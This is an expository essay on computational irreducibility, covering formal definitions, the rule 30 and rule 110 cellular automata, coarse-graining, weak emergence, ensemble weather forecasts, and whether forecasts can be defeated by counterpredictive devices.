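Zwirn and Delahaye therefore had to define exactly what counts as "something close to" the earlier rows. Let S(n) be the running time of the fastest program that writes out every row in order up to row n. For rule 30, S(n) is of order n². Another program approximates this simulation if data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on appear on its tape in order, and one fixed decoder can turn each rᵢ into row i in a time that becomes negligible, as i grows, compared with S(i)/i, the average time the simulation spends on a row. An automaton is irreducible if every program that computes row n for all n approximates the simulation in this sense.

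They then prove that no program can compute the rows of an irreducible automaton more than a constant factor faster than the simulation does. Let M be any program that computes row n for every n. Since M is an approximation, one can pause it each time a piece of data appears, run the decoder and write out the row. This modified program writes every row, so it takes at least order S(n) steps. The pauses take up a negligible part of S(n), so M itself takes order S(n) steps.

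The proof is sound, but the definition allows too little time for decoding. For rule 30, S(i)/i is of order i, so the decoder's time has to become negligible compared with i. The decoder therefore cannot write, or even read, all 2i + 1 cells of row i. It can only change a small fraction of the cells in a row that is already on the tape.

A machine can advance rule 30 two steps in each pass by using a 32-entry table that gives a cell's colour from five cells two rows above. If n is odd, it finishes with one ordinary step. If n is even, it never writes an odd row. To recover an odd row from the even one before it, a decoder would have to apply the rule along the whole row, which takes order i steps and exceeds the budget. The two-step machine is therefore not an approximation, so rule 30 does not count as irreducible under the definition, even though the machine is faster only by a constant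 factor. The same objection applies to any automaton in which a fixed share of the cells keeps changing from row to row, which is the kind of automaton the definition was meant for.

Zwirn's revision two years later removes this objection. The decoder may now take order T(i)/i steps, where T is the running time of the best program of any kind. It also receives the numbers n and i, and the same data may serve for several rows. If rule 30 has no shortcut, the decoder has order i steps, which is enough to read an even-numbered row and apply the rule once. Zwirn explains that a smaller limit would leave too little time to write the row. He also separates strongly irreducible functions, which one must compute the long way for every n, from irreducible ones, which one must compute the long way for infinitely many n. If irreducibility required this for every n, inserting a 1 between every two values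 could turn an irreducible function into a reducible one.

The revised definition still seems to exclude rule 30, because a machine can compute the pattern in a different order. Each cell depends on the previous cell of its own diagonal, counting diagonals parallel to the left edge, and on one cell in each of the two diagonals to the left. A machine can therefore complete one diagonal at a time down to row n, remembering only the last two and setting aside the final cell of each as part of its answer. It updates the same order n² cells as a row-by-row simulation, but the only complete row it ever holds in memory is the last. Nobody knows a decoder that could recover row i from the machine's memory in order i steps. Since this machine saves no work, requiring a particular path appears to be the wrong way to capture irreducibility. Neither machine is a counterexample to the plain requirement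 about speed, which Zwirn and Delahaye set aside.

### Candidates with shortcuts

Zwirn and Delahaye leave it as an open problem to prove that a specific, explicitly defined object is irreducible. They suggest six candidates, but four of them have shortcuts. For example, repeated squaring computes 2ⁿ much faster than n doublings. Computing n! by writing out every factorial up to n! takes order n² log n digits, but multiplying the numbers from 1 to n in balanced pairs, with a fast multiplication method, takes little more than order n steps.

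Their third candidate is the nth prime number. In the nineteenth century Ernst Meissel found a way to count the primes below a limit x without finding them all, and modern versions of his method take roughly x^(2/3) steps. To find the nth prime, one estimates where it lies, counts the primes up to that point and searches the short stretch that remains. The fourth candidate is the map x → 4x(1 − x) with a limited number of digits. If this means the computer rounds every value to a fixed number of digits, there are finitely many possible values, so the sequence eventually enters a repeating cycle. The nth value can then be found from a remainder after division by the cycle's length.

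Rules 30 and 110 are the other two candidates. In 2013 Zwirn himself used 3ⁿ as an example of a function that does not require all the earlier values, and offered two new candidates. One counts how many of the first n words in some list belong to a given set. This cannot be irreducible for every set, because if the words are numbers and the set is the primes, Meissel's method is a shortcut. The other numbers the starting patterns in the Game of Life and counts how many of those up to number n are still alive after n steps. Running them all seems to be the only way to find this count, but Zwirn has no proof.

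### Gorard's slowdown theorem

In *The Slowdown Theorem* (2018), Jonathan Gorard set out to prove Wolfram's conjecture for a large class of physical systems instead of for cellular automata. He considers a system that contains a computer connected to an experiment. In his example, the computer's output sets the position of a cannon, which fires a particle at a sharp wedge. The particle bounces up into one detector or down into another.

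Suppose that for every such system, some program can predict the result in fewer steps than the system takes. Then we can program the computer to run this predictor on its own system and aim the cannon so that the particle goes the opposite way from the one predicted. The prediction is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption. Gorard concludes that at least one such system is irreducible.

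The argument assumes that the system is deterministic, obeys classical physics and has separate, countable states. It also assumes that nothing outside interferes with the system and that a Turing machine can compute everything it does. Gorard accepts that the argument does not apply to quantum measurements, and he regards a system that could compute more than a Turing machine as the only other exception.

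The proof by contradiction has another gap. It assumes that each system has some predictor, possibly a different one for each. But the computer in the proof must contain the predictor for a system that includes that computer, and it can be sure of having the right one only if a single predictor works for all systems or there is a general recipe for constructing them. The argument therefore shows that no general predictor exists for systems that can use its predictions to make them false, but not that any particular system lacks a predictor of its own. Gorard's formal definition makes this problem worse, because it calls a computation reducible if another machine of the same type gets the result for one fixed input in fewer steps. A long calculation with a short answer then counts as reducible, because a machine can just print the answer.

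Gorard also concludes that the outcome of such an experiment can be undecidable, since the calculation can take arbitrarily many steps. This does not follow, because adding two numbers takes arbitrarily many steps too if the numbers are long enough, and it always produces an answer. He infers further that we could test the hypothesis of a Turing-computable universe only against past events, because no simulation could get ahead of the universe. But eclipse forecasts do get ahead, since they simulate only a small part of the universe, and neither the Sun nor the Moon reacts to the forecast.

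### Predicting rule 110 is P-complete

*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proves that predicting a cell of rule 110 after t steps, from a given starting row of about t cells, is P-complete. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time limited by a fixed power of the length of the input. The prediction problem is in P because simulation takes order t² steps. A problem in P is P-complete if one can easily translate every other problem in P into it. Neary and Woods derived the P-completeness of rule 110 prediction from the polynomial slowdown that also repaired Wolfram's argument about outrunning universal systems.

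P-completeness is evidence that a problem does not split into parts that many processors can work on at once. Rule 90 does split this way, because each later cell is the XOR of a known selection of starting cells, and a parallel computer can combine t values in about log t rounds by working in pairs. If there were a comparably fast parallel method for rule 110, using a number of processors limited by a power of t, every problem in P would have one. Most computer scientists think that unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible.

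The result is therefore conditional, and it concerns the hardest starting rows rather than typical ones. It also does not rule out considerably faster prediction on an ordinary computer, such as in t^1.5 steps instead of t². Rules that look unlike rule 110 can also be P-complete to predict. One example is Life Without Death, an automaton that Griffeath and Moore studied, in which a cell turns on when exactly three of its neighbours are on and never turns off again, so each cell changes at most once.

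### The Rule 30 prize problems

There is no comparable result for rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered a total of 30,000 dollars in prizes for three problems about the centre column that grows from a single black cell. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

Problem 1 is whether the column ever becomes periodic. The billion known cells cannot settle this, because a sequence can look random for a long time before it starts to repeat. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays the same colour for at least a million steps. Rule 30 has a striped region on the left whose edge moves away from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per step, with irregular fluctuations. Nobody has proved that no fluctuation will ever bring the stripes back across the centre.

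Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Since new cell = left XOR (centre OR right), it follows that left = new XOR (centre OR right), so two neighbouring columns determine the whole pattern to their left. If both repeated with some period from some row onwards, every column further left would repeat with the same period from the same row. But a column far enough to the left is still white for more than one full period after that row, so it would have to stay white for ever, yet it turns black when the edge of the pattern reaches it.

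The argument needs two columns. A single column can be constant in principle, but Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved in September that no column ever becomes constant if the pattern starts from finitely many black cells. If the centre stays white forever and the starting row is not entirely white, the sideways rule forces the left half of that row, cell by cell, to end in an endless alternation of black and white, which is impossible in a row with finitely many black cells. If the centre stays black forever, the column to its left must stay white, which the same argument rules out. In Rule 90, a column can stay constant from a finite start, because two black cells placed on either side of the centre keep it white permanently.

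Condrey notes that Jen's work had already ruled out columns that eventually stay black. The next case, a column that eventually alternates between black and white, is open, and Condrey's method for ruling out constant columns does not easily extend to it. A finite start whose black cells lie within w cells of the centre can keep the centre constant for at most w + 2 rows. For alternating columns, Condrey shows only that some such start can sustain the alternation for at least about w rows, and gives no upper limit.

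Problem 2 is whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. Among the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 are white. If the starting row is random, with a fair coin deciding each cell, the answer is easy. The left cell is then independent of the other two, and XOR with an independent fair coin gives a fair result. The whole new row is again a row of independent fair coins, so this continues for ever. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) contains a version of this theorem and rightly warns that it has no bearing on the single black cell. (Its proof drops the condition of independence, which it needs: a coin XORed with itself always gives 0.)

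Problem 3, on irreducibility, is whether every method of computing the nth centre cell needs at least order n steps. Running the rule takes order n² cell updates. The formal statement is stricter, since it would also exclude a method that takes exactly n steps. Wolfram strongly suspects that rule 30 is irreducible. He knew of no method that takes n^γ steps with γ below 2, and his attempts with neural networks and statistical tests found nothing. If every method does need at least order n steps, the column cannot become periodic, because dividing by the period and taking the remainder would then give the colour of any later cell almost at once.

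A proof that order n steps are necessary would show only that no method can take substantially fewer steps than the automaton itself, which takes n parallel steps. It would not show that rule 30 is irreducible on an ordinary computer, where a method that took n steps instead of n² would be a large shortcut.

The results proved so far are much weaker. Wolfram listed even a lower limit of order log n, roughly the time it takes to read the digits of n, as still unproved. One way to find a cell in about that time would be to use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the digits of n one by one. Two states are enough for the Thue–Morse sequence, whose nth term depends only on whether n has an odd or even number of 1s in binary. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells of rule 30's centre column to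 show that an automaton reading the lowest digit first would need at least 8,191 states. This rules out small automata, but not larger ones or other kinds of program.

### Natural systems

Nobody has proved that any natural system is computationally irreducible. Wolfram suspects that the motion of three bodies under gravity is irreducible, as well as the three-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Gorard conjectures that it is undecidable in general whether a body will ever escape from a group held together by gravity. Zwirn and Delahaye only raise the possibility that the processes leading from inanimate matter to life, or from neurons to consciousness, are irreducible.

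Proofs are lacking partly because it is hard in general to show that no fast method exists, a difficulty that has also left far more famous questions in computer science open. Natural systems add a further obstacle, because the theorems concern running times as n grows without limit, while the Earth's atmosphere has one history, and for any finite stretch of it there is a program that simply prints the result. A proof could only be about equations that model the atmosphere, for all starting states and all lengths of time. Meteorologists would have to judge whether the atmosphere follows those equations closely enough for the proof to matter.

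## What stays predictable in an irreducible system

Irreducibility concerns the exact and complete outcome of a process, which few people want when they ask about the future. *Prediction* (2010) points out that the air molecules in an office collide so often that nobody can predict any one molecule's path for more than a few collisions. The room's temperature in an hour is still easy to forecast, because temperature is an average over all the molecules. Physicists call replacing an exact description with a less detailed one coarse-graining.

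Nobody has proved that the motion of the office's molecules is irreducible, so the office is not a clean test. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld instead studied the 256 elementary cellular automata, where one can check every case exactly. They published a longer account in 2006, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

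### Grouping cells into blocks

Their method cuts the row into blocks of N cells and assigns a colour to each of the 2ᴺ possible blocks. Several blocks share a colour, so the new row contains less information than the old one. The coloured blocks form a cellular automaton themselves if the colours of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's colour N steps later. This can be checked by running the original rule for N steps on every possible row of 3N cells. Three blocks are enough because influence travels at most one cell per step, so a block's contents N steps later depend only on that block and the ones on either side. If A is the original rule, B is the blocks' rule and P is the colouring, then P(Aᴺ(row)) = B(P(row)) for every row. Running the cells for N steps and then colouring the blocks gives the same result as colouring the blocks first and running the blocks'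 rule for one step.

Rule 146 is an example that can be checked by hand. A white cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are black. From a random starting row, the pattern looks random. The cells can be grouped into blocks of three, where a block counts as black if all three cells are black and white otherwise.

If three neighbouring blocks are black, they form a run of nine black cells. The run loses at most one cell at each end per step, so at least seven, then five, then three cells stay black, and the middle block is still black after three steps. The reverse also holds. Suppose three adjacent cells are black. Each must have come from 111, 100 or 001, the only patterns that give black. If the first came from 100, the second must have come from 001, and then the third came from 010 or 011, which give white. If the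 first came from 001, the second is already white. So the first came from 111, which means the other two did as well, and all five cells above them were black. By the same reasoning, there were seven black cells one row earlier and nine the row before that.

A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were black. This is rule 128, one of the simplest rules, and its result can be found without running every step. A block is black after 3t steps exactly when the 6t + 3 starting cells centred on it were all black. For three million steps, this means checking at most about six million cells and stopping at the first white one, whereas running rule 146 takes trillions of cell updates.

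The forecast is exact and quick to compute, but it gives almost no information. "White" covers seven of the eight possible blocks, and in a random starting row the chance that a given block is black after 30 steps is 1 in 2⁶³. Israeli and Goldenfeld also changed a few starting cells without changing the colour of any block. The difference spread through rule 146's pattern without limit, while the coarse pattern stayed the same. They call such lost detail "relevant" because it affects the later history of the cells. Detail is "irrelevant" when the blocks it distinguishes lead to the same long-run behaviour, so they can be merged without affecting it. Merging only irrelevant detail leaves a rule as complex as the original, so any real simplification has to discard some relevant detail.

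A coarse rule can also preserve useful information. Rule 184 is a toy model of a one-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and coloured each block by the number of cars in it. The resulting three-colour rule shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where there is a jam, but it no longer gives the position of each car.

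### Rule 110 and the sixteen failures

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. Blocks of two cells were enough for about a third of them. By comparison, a block of two cells has four states, and only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules has a two-colour coarse version. Coarse-graining never turned a simple rule into a complicated one.

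Rule 110 was among the 240, and it matters most because it is the only elementary rule that anybody has proved universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld call it irreducible for that reason, although universality shows only that some of its starting rows are hard to predict. They reduced it to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. In rule 110, the pattern 01010 can occur only in the starting row. So if one calls a block of five cells black when it reads 01010 and white otherwise, every block is white from the first coarse step onwards. This prediction is correct for all time, but it covers only the absence of one pattern, and Israeli and Goldenfeld describe it as trivial. Their other coarse versions of rule 110 discard only irrelevant detail. With blocks of 12 cells, for instance, 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks are redundant, which reduces the work by a constant factor.

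They looked for better examples among other universal automata, including one by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik that has 14 colours and a rule table with some entries left open. When they filled these entries with "keep the same colour", blocks of two cells obeyed a four-colour rule in which nothing ever changes. This simpler rule captures three kinds of lasting structure in the pattern but omits everything that happens between them. Another example combines rules 110 and 128 in a single automaton. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are predictable, but only because they don't depend on the letters.

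These results prove that some aspects of a universal system can be easy to predict. They do not support the stronger claim in *Prediction* that rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable when viewed coarsely. Israeli and Goldenfeld count a system as predictable if any coarse version of it has a shortcut, and a single forbidden pattern is enough to meet that definition.

The sixteen failures are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, ran a bigger search, testing every pair of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to assign black or white to the 128 possible seven-cell blocks, so they abandoned each partial assignment as soon as it led to a contradiction. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, none for these sixteen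 rules. Nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse version at any block size.

The method used for rule 110 cannot work for any of the sixteen rules, because they never lose a pattern as rule 110 loses 01010. In rule 30, changing the left neighbour always changes the result, so one can construct a row that produces any given finite pattern by choosing the cells from right to left. In each of the other fifteen, changing one of the two neighbours always changes the result, so a similar construction works. This property does not make a rule irreducible, and rule 154 looks fairly simple.

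Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed only for lack of computing power. The table for a large block is enormous, but it contains no more information than the eight entries of the original rule, and they conjecture that tables this regular almost always allow some coarse version. In their experiments with random rules, the success rate approached 100 per cent as the tables became more regular. Part of that evidence comes from missing patterns, which cannot help with rule 30, and the rest comes from tables they generated for the purpose.

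### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram wrote in 2002 that irreducible systems still have aspects that are easy to predict, which he called "superficial computational reducibility". In rule 30, for example, every cell outside the triangle that spreads from the first black cell is white, and a very short computation can check whether a cell lies outside it. Wolfram notes that in rule 110 one can skip ahead a limited number of steps wherever only a few well-separated structures are moving across the background, since nothing else happens until they meet. He adds that almost any regularity we notice in a system reflects some reducibility. According to Wolfram, theoretical science works on these predictable aspects and is always worth trying, since nobody can know in advance how far they extend.

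Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that an irreducible system always has "an infinite number of pockets of computational reducibility", and that these pockets make science possible. But even an infinite number of them may not include the one somebody needs. In rule 30, for example, the repeating diagonals are not enough to work out the centre column.

### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition of emergence on the facts that have no such shortcut. People call a property emergent if a system's parts produce it and yet it seems independent of them, as a tornado seems independent of its molecules. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale fact weakly emergent if one can derive it from the starting state and the small-scale rules, but only by simulation. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts, an idea Bedau finds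 "uncomfortably like magic".

Bedau's main example is a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, the R pentomino, which expands, scatters debris and throws off gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid for ever. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it ever stops growing is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau holds that even Laplace's intelligence would have to simulate the pattern, though much faster than we can, so the need to simulate is not a human weakness. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites Jessica Wilson's objection that defining emergence by what one can derive describes only our knowledge, not a feature of the world.

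Weakly emergent facts can still obey laws that make them partly predictable. If one runs the Game of Life from many random grids, most of them soon produce a glider. Once these simulations have established the proportion, one can give the probability for a new random grid without running it.

Bedau describes a richer case, Norman Packard's model of simple creatures that search for food, reproduce and mutate. When the creatures' mutation rates could also evolve, the rates tended to settle between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. In one run, Bedau and his colleagues scrambled all the genes that control behaviour. The mutation rates rose sharply while the population relearned how to find food, then fell back to their earlier level. Someone who has watched enough runs can forecast this recovery, but not which creature will survive.

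### Degrees of success

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only by the highest standards, such as perfect precision or arbitrarily long times, and that no real science meets those standards. So if Bedau calls a phenomenon emergent whenever nobody can predict it perfectly without simulating it, every natural phenomenon is emergent, but if he counts a good approximation as prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that emergent facts are unpredictable.

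The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures such partial success by comparing a forecaster's probabilities with what happens. For each day, one takes the difference between the probability given to each outcome and 1 if it occurred or 0 if it did not, then adds up the squares of these differences. The score is the average of the daily totals and ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for fully confident forecasts that are always wrong. Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines two forecasters who each name the right weather on six days out of ten. The one who is always 60 per cent confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90 per cent confident scores 0.66. The overconfident forecaster does worse than someone who knows nothing and says "50 per cent" every day, which would score 0.5.

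The dilemma is a good objection to Bedau, but Tabatabaei Ghomi goes too far in claiming that irreducibility always disappears under a coarse description. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's work, which is the evidence cited for this claim, the sixteen rules resisted coarse-graining, and most coarse versions of rule 110 stayed as complex as the original. Irreducibility allows approximate forecasts but doesn't guarantee that good ones exist.

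### Ensemble weather forecasts

Even when forecasters can't predict the exact course of the weather, they can estimate the probabilities of different outcomes. They do this with an ensemble forecast, a set of simulations that start from slightly different states and use slightly altered versions of the model. According to the *Fact sheet* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the variations represent the unavoidable uncertainty in the observations and the approximations in the model. *Ensemble Forecasts Initial Perturbation* (Lang, 2024) describes a set of 51 simulations, made up of 50 with altered starting states and one unaltered control. If 13 of the 51 produce a storm, the estimated probability of a storm is roughly 25 per cent.

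The ensemble deals with chaos, and it takes more computation than a single forecast. Coarse-graining lets the forecast finish before the weather arrives, because each simulation tracks the average state of the air in boxes roughly ten kilometres across instead of the molecules. Unlike the blocks of rule 146, these boxes do not follow an exact rule of their own. A thundercloud smaller than a box affects the box's average, so the model has to estimate that effect. This is one reason for varying the model as well as the starting state.

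Nine and a half days before the storm Sandy struck New Jersey in October 2012, and two days before it formed, the ensemble gave a 25 per cent probability of a severe wind storm in the north-eastern United States (ECMWF, 2013). A single event can't show that this figure was right, but forecasters check whether, over many such forecasts, storms follow about a quarter of them. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* notes that low probabilities are often too low and high ones too high, and recommends statistical corrections.

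A second check is whether the simulations differ from one another by as much as the forecast typically misses the actual weather. If they do, the ratio of the first quantity to the second is 1. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) finds that for ECMWF's ensemble the ratio is 1.24 one day ahead, so the simulations differ too much, and then settles just above 1. Ten days ahead, when no single simulation is reliable, the differences between simulations are therefore still a nearly correct measure of the forecast's typical error.

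Weather models can produce good probabilities without simulating the physics. Machine-learning models instead learn from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) calls ECMWF's ensemble the long-standing gold standard among physics-based systems, but its main comparison is with WeatherNext 2, an earlier machine-learning model.

The physicist Tim Palmer helped develop the ensemble and recounts its history in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018). He has since used coarse-grained variables in an account of human choice.

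### Forecasting people

People forecast one another in much the same way. Ted's wife knows his habits, so she can predict that he will go to the fridge during the match without knowing the state of the world in 1900 or of a single neuron in his brain. A supermarket knows less about Ted than she does, yet it can closely estimate how much beer the whole town will buy that evening. Both forecasts can succeed even if the processes in Ted's brain are irreducible.

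A question about a person can leave out nearly every detail of her body and still be hard to answer. Whether she will take a job, for example, may depend on a long chain of thought, just as a computer's one-word answer may depend on a trillion steps. Suppose she decides to take the job if the centre cell of rule 30 is black in row two billion. A friend who knows her plan, and knows that almost exactly half of the first billion centre cells are black, can put the probability that she takes it at 50 per cent. Unless rule 30 has a shortcut, the friend can improve on that estimate only by carrying out about as much computation as the automaton does.

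## Can a predictor inside the system succeed?

Even if rule 30 has no shortcut, a forecaster who wants to know its two-billionth centre cell may still get the answer in time. The argument that nobody inside a system can foresee an irreducible process needs two premises besides irreducibility:

1. The process is computationally irreducible.
2. The predictor is part of the same system as the process.
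3. The predictor computes no faster than the process does.
4. Therefore the predictor never has the answer before the process produces it.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is slightly too strong, because irreducibility allows savings by a constant factor, and a calculation that takes half as long as the event still gives a forecast. For example, a machine with a 32-entry table can advance rule 30 two rows in each pass.

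### A fast computer and a slow process

Nobody has proved that any natural process is irreducible, or that rule 30 is when it grows from a single black cell, but suppose they are. We can be more confident that the predictor is inside the system, since any predictor we could build is part of the world. The predictor therefore obeys the same laws as the process and cannot use hardware that those laws forbid. It can still run faster than most processes, because most run far below the speed that the laws allow.

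Suppose a long row of lamps runs rule 30, starting with one lamp lit and updating once a second. A visitor wants to know whether the centre lamp will be lit after a million updates, which is eleven and a half days away. Simulating the lamps that far takes about a trillion cell updates. An ordinary processor can easily do ten billion a second, because it can pack 64 cells into one number and update them together, so the visitor's computer can find the answer in about 100 seconds.

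The computer performs every update that the lamps perform, so its success is compatible with the irreducibility of rule 30. Zwirn and Delahaye do not count using a faster computer as prediction, but the visitor has predicted what the lamp would do in the ordinary sense of the word.

The computer eventually falls behind the lamps. The lamps all change at once, so they reach row n in n seconds, while the computer needs about n²/10¹⁰ seconds. The two times are equal at row ten billion, after about 317 years. A visitor with a second row of lamps that updates a thousand times a second would stay ahead of the artist's lamps indefinitely. If the artist's lamps already changed as fast as physics permits, nobody could compute the rows more than a constant factor faster, although someone who learned the starting row early enough could still finish first.

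The premise about speed therefore holds for some pairs of predictor and process but not others, and neither irreducibility nor being part of the same system guarantees it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) illustrates this with two agents, Alice and Bob. The amount of computation required does not rule out Alice predicting Bob, because she needs only slightly more computing power than he has.

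The visitor also has complete data, since the whole starting state is one lit lamp. Simulating a brain would require measuring it first, and Aaronson discusses whether chaos and the limits of quantum measurement might prevent anyone from learning enough about a brain without destroying it. That obstacle would be separate from irreducibility.

### Lloyd's theorems about deciders

Some limits on prediction apply no matter how fast the hardware is. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) derives two from the theory of computation. He defines a decider as anything that takes in a problem and answers yes or no, such as a thermostat or a dog choosing between fighting and fleeing. He assumes that a Turing machine can simulate any decider.

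The first result holds even if the predictor has unlimited time. No single program can predict, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will answer yes, answer no, or never answer. Every yes-or-no program is a decider, so such a predictor would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Real deciders run out of time, and Lloyd allows for this. Each decider gets a limit of T steps, which may grow with the length of the input, and silence at the deadline counts as no. (A dog that has not decided to flee by then must fight.) Predicting every decider is now computable, since a program can run any decider until its deadline and see. Lloyd proves that no general method can always do it within T steps. To see why, number the deciders and the problems and write their answers in a table, which might begin like this:

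| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The answers on the diagonal are yes, no, yes. Let g be a decider that gives the opposite answers: no to problem 1, yes to problem 2, no to problem 3, and so on down the table. It disagrees with every decider in the table on at least one problem. Now suppose some method could find any entry in the table within T steps. Then g could use it to look up each diagonal entry and reverse it within T steps, since the reversal takes negligible time. So g would be one of the time-limited deciders and have its own row. But on the problem with the same number as that row, g would have to give both the answer in the table and its opposite. This is impossible, so every general method must sometimes take more than T steps. This is the time hierarchy theorem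 applied to decisions.

A particular decider can still be easy to predict under the theorem. Lloyd writes that anybody who wants to predict a decision must put in, on average, at least as much effort as the decider, but the proof shows only that each general method is slow in some cases. Someone who agonises for an hour over every request and then always says yes is easy to predict. Lloyd recalls that at a restaurant in Santa Fe he would study the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

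The theorem also doesn't prevent a slightly more powerful predictor from predicting every decider. Aaronson notes that the bound is almost tight, because a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate every program that takes n² steps, once the inputs are long enough. Lloyd accepts that a computer might one day simulate a person's brain faster than the brain works and tell her what she will decide before she decides it.

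Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, use a similar construction to argue that a free choice must involve something uncomputable and outside physics. This does not follow, because every agent could be an ordinary program even if no single program can predict all agents.

The diagonal argument can also be used to design a physical experiment. For any deterministic predictor with a known limit on its running time, *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) constructs an experiment that runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself, then makes the first digit of the result the opposite of the forecast. A theorem of Kleene's guarantees that the experiment can contain this description. As with Gorard's cannon, the predictor has to be inside the apparatus. A second predictor with enough time to simulate both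 the apparatus and the first predictor can forecast the result correctly.

### Devices that defy forecasts

A much simpler device can make any forecast wrong if the forecast has to be entered into it. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a forecast of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Philosophers call such a box a counterpredictive device, and building one takes only a battery and a switch.

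Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put the difficulty in symbols. Let P be the forecast and A what the box does. A correct forecast requires P = A, but the box is wired to do the opposite of the forecast it receives, so A = not-P. Then P = not-P, which has no solution, so more knowledge, memory or speed would not help. The box performs almost no computation, so this limit on prediction has nothing to do with irreducibility.

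Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even under classical physics a predictor cannot foresee its own future, partly because a machine cannot fully describe its own activity of describing. He also used Gödel's theorem to question whether a computer can foretell which mathematical questions it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a computer that responds to such questions with an error message, which it could easily foresee.

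Donald MacKay argued from 1960 onwards that no forecast of a person's choice is true in the full sense, because her learning of the forecast or believing it could make it false. That standard is too strict, because "She will take the train" may be true even if she would have driven had someone told her the forecast.

Michael Scriven's 1965 version does not require the forecaster to announce the prediction. The person being predicted has the same data and computing power as the forecaster, works out what the forecaster will predict, and does the opposite. Several critics replied that the outcome then depends on who calculates faster. Rummens and Cuypers avoid this problem by requiring the forecaster to commit to a prediction at a fixed time, which leaves the device being predicted time to respond.

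### Determinism and the sealed forecast

All of this is consistent with determinism. Suppose the forecaster is a computer whose program prints "green" whenever it finds no consistent answer. It finds none, prints "green", and the box flashes red. The laws and the earlier state of the world fixed both events. An observer in the next room who knows the program can work out the whole sequence and correctly predict "red", because the box never receives that prediction.

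Rummens and Cuypers describe this successful observer as outside the universe, but the observer only needs to keep the forecast from affecting the box. They make a similar point about Jupiter, whose future position we can calculate because our calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit. A forecast locked in a safe until the box has flashed can be correct for the same reason. Even the computer can store the correct forecast, "I shall print green and the box will flash red", if it has access to its own program. It just cannot enter "red" in the box and be right.

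An announced forecast can still be correct. When an agent chooses between two acts, the choice can depend on the forecast in only four ways. The agent can always do the first act, always do the second, do whatever the forecast says, or do the opposite. A correct forecast is impossible only in the last case. Rummens and Cuypers, by contrast, expect that equations in which an act depends on its own forecast will generally have no solution.

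When a system responds gradually to a forecast, there is always a forecast that can be announced and still be correct. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote, but loses a quarter of a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50, because supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60 would be wrong, since the candidate would then get 57.5. A forecast of 58 would lower the candidate's vote by two points and be right. In general, if the result changes without jumps as the forecast goes from 0 to 100, the two must be equal at some value. The box has no such value because its response jumps from one light to the other.

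### Ismael's explanation and the replies

Ismael finds a deeper puzzle in the box. In a deterministic world, the complete state at some past time fixes which light will flash. Suppose a system inside the world, which she calls a natural oracle, knows that state and can calculate without limit. Its forecast should be correct, yet the box will make it false. Such boxes are obviously possible, so natural oracles must be impossible, and Ismael asks why.

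She answers that nothing inside a world can know its complete state. In a Newtonian world, however long a list of past events is, the laws allow a world that contains all of those events and something more, perhaps a distant mass whose pull changes what happens next. The list determines the future only if nothing else exists, and collecting more facts never establishes that.

In special relativity, the obstacle is the same as with Mary's star. Influences that have not yet reached the forecaster can still reach the box. If the box flashes one second after the forecast, a radio pulse that is 200,000 kilometres away when the forecaster speaks can arrive in time to jam it.

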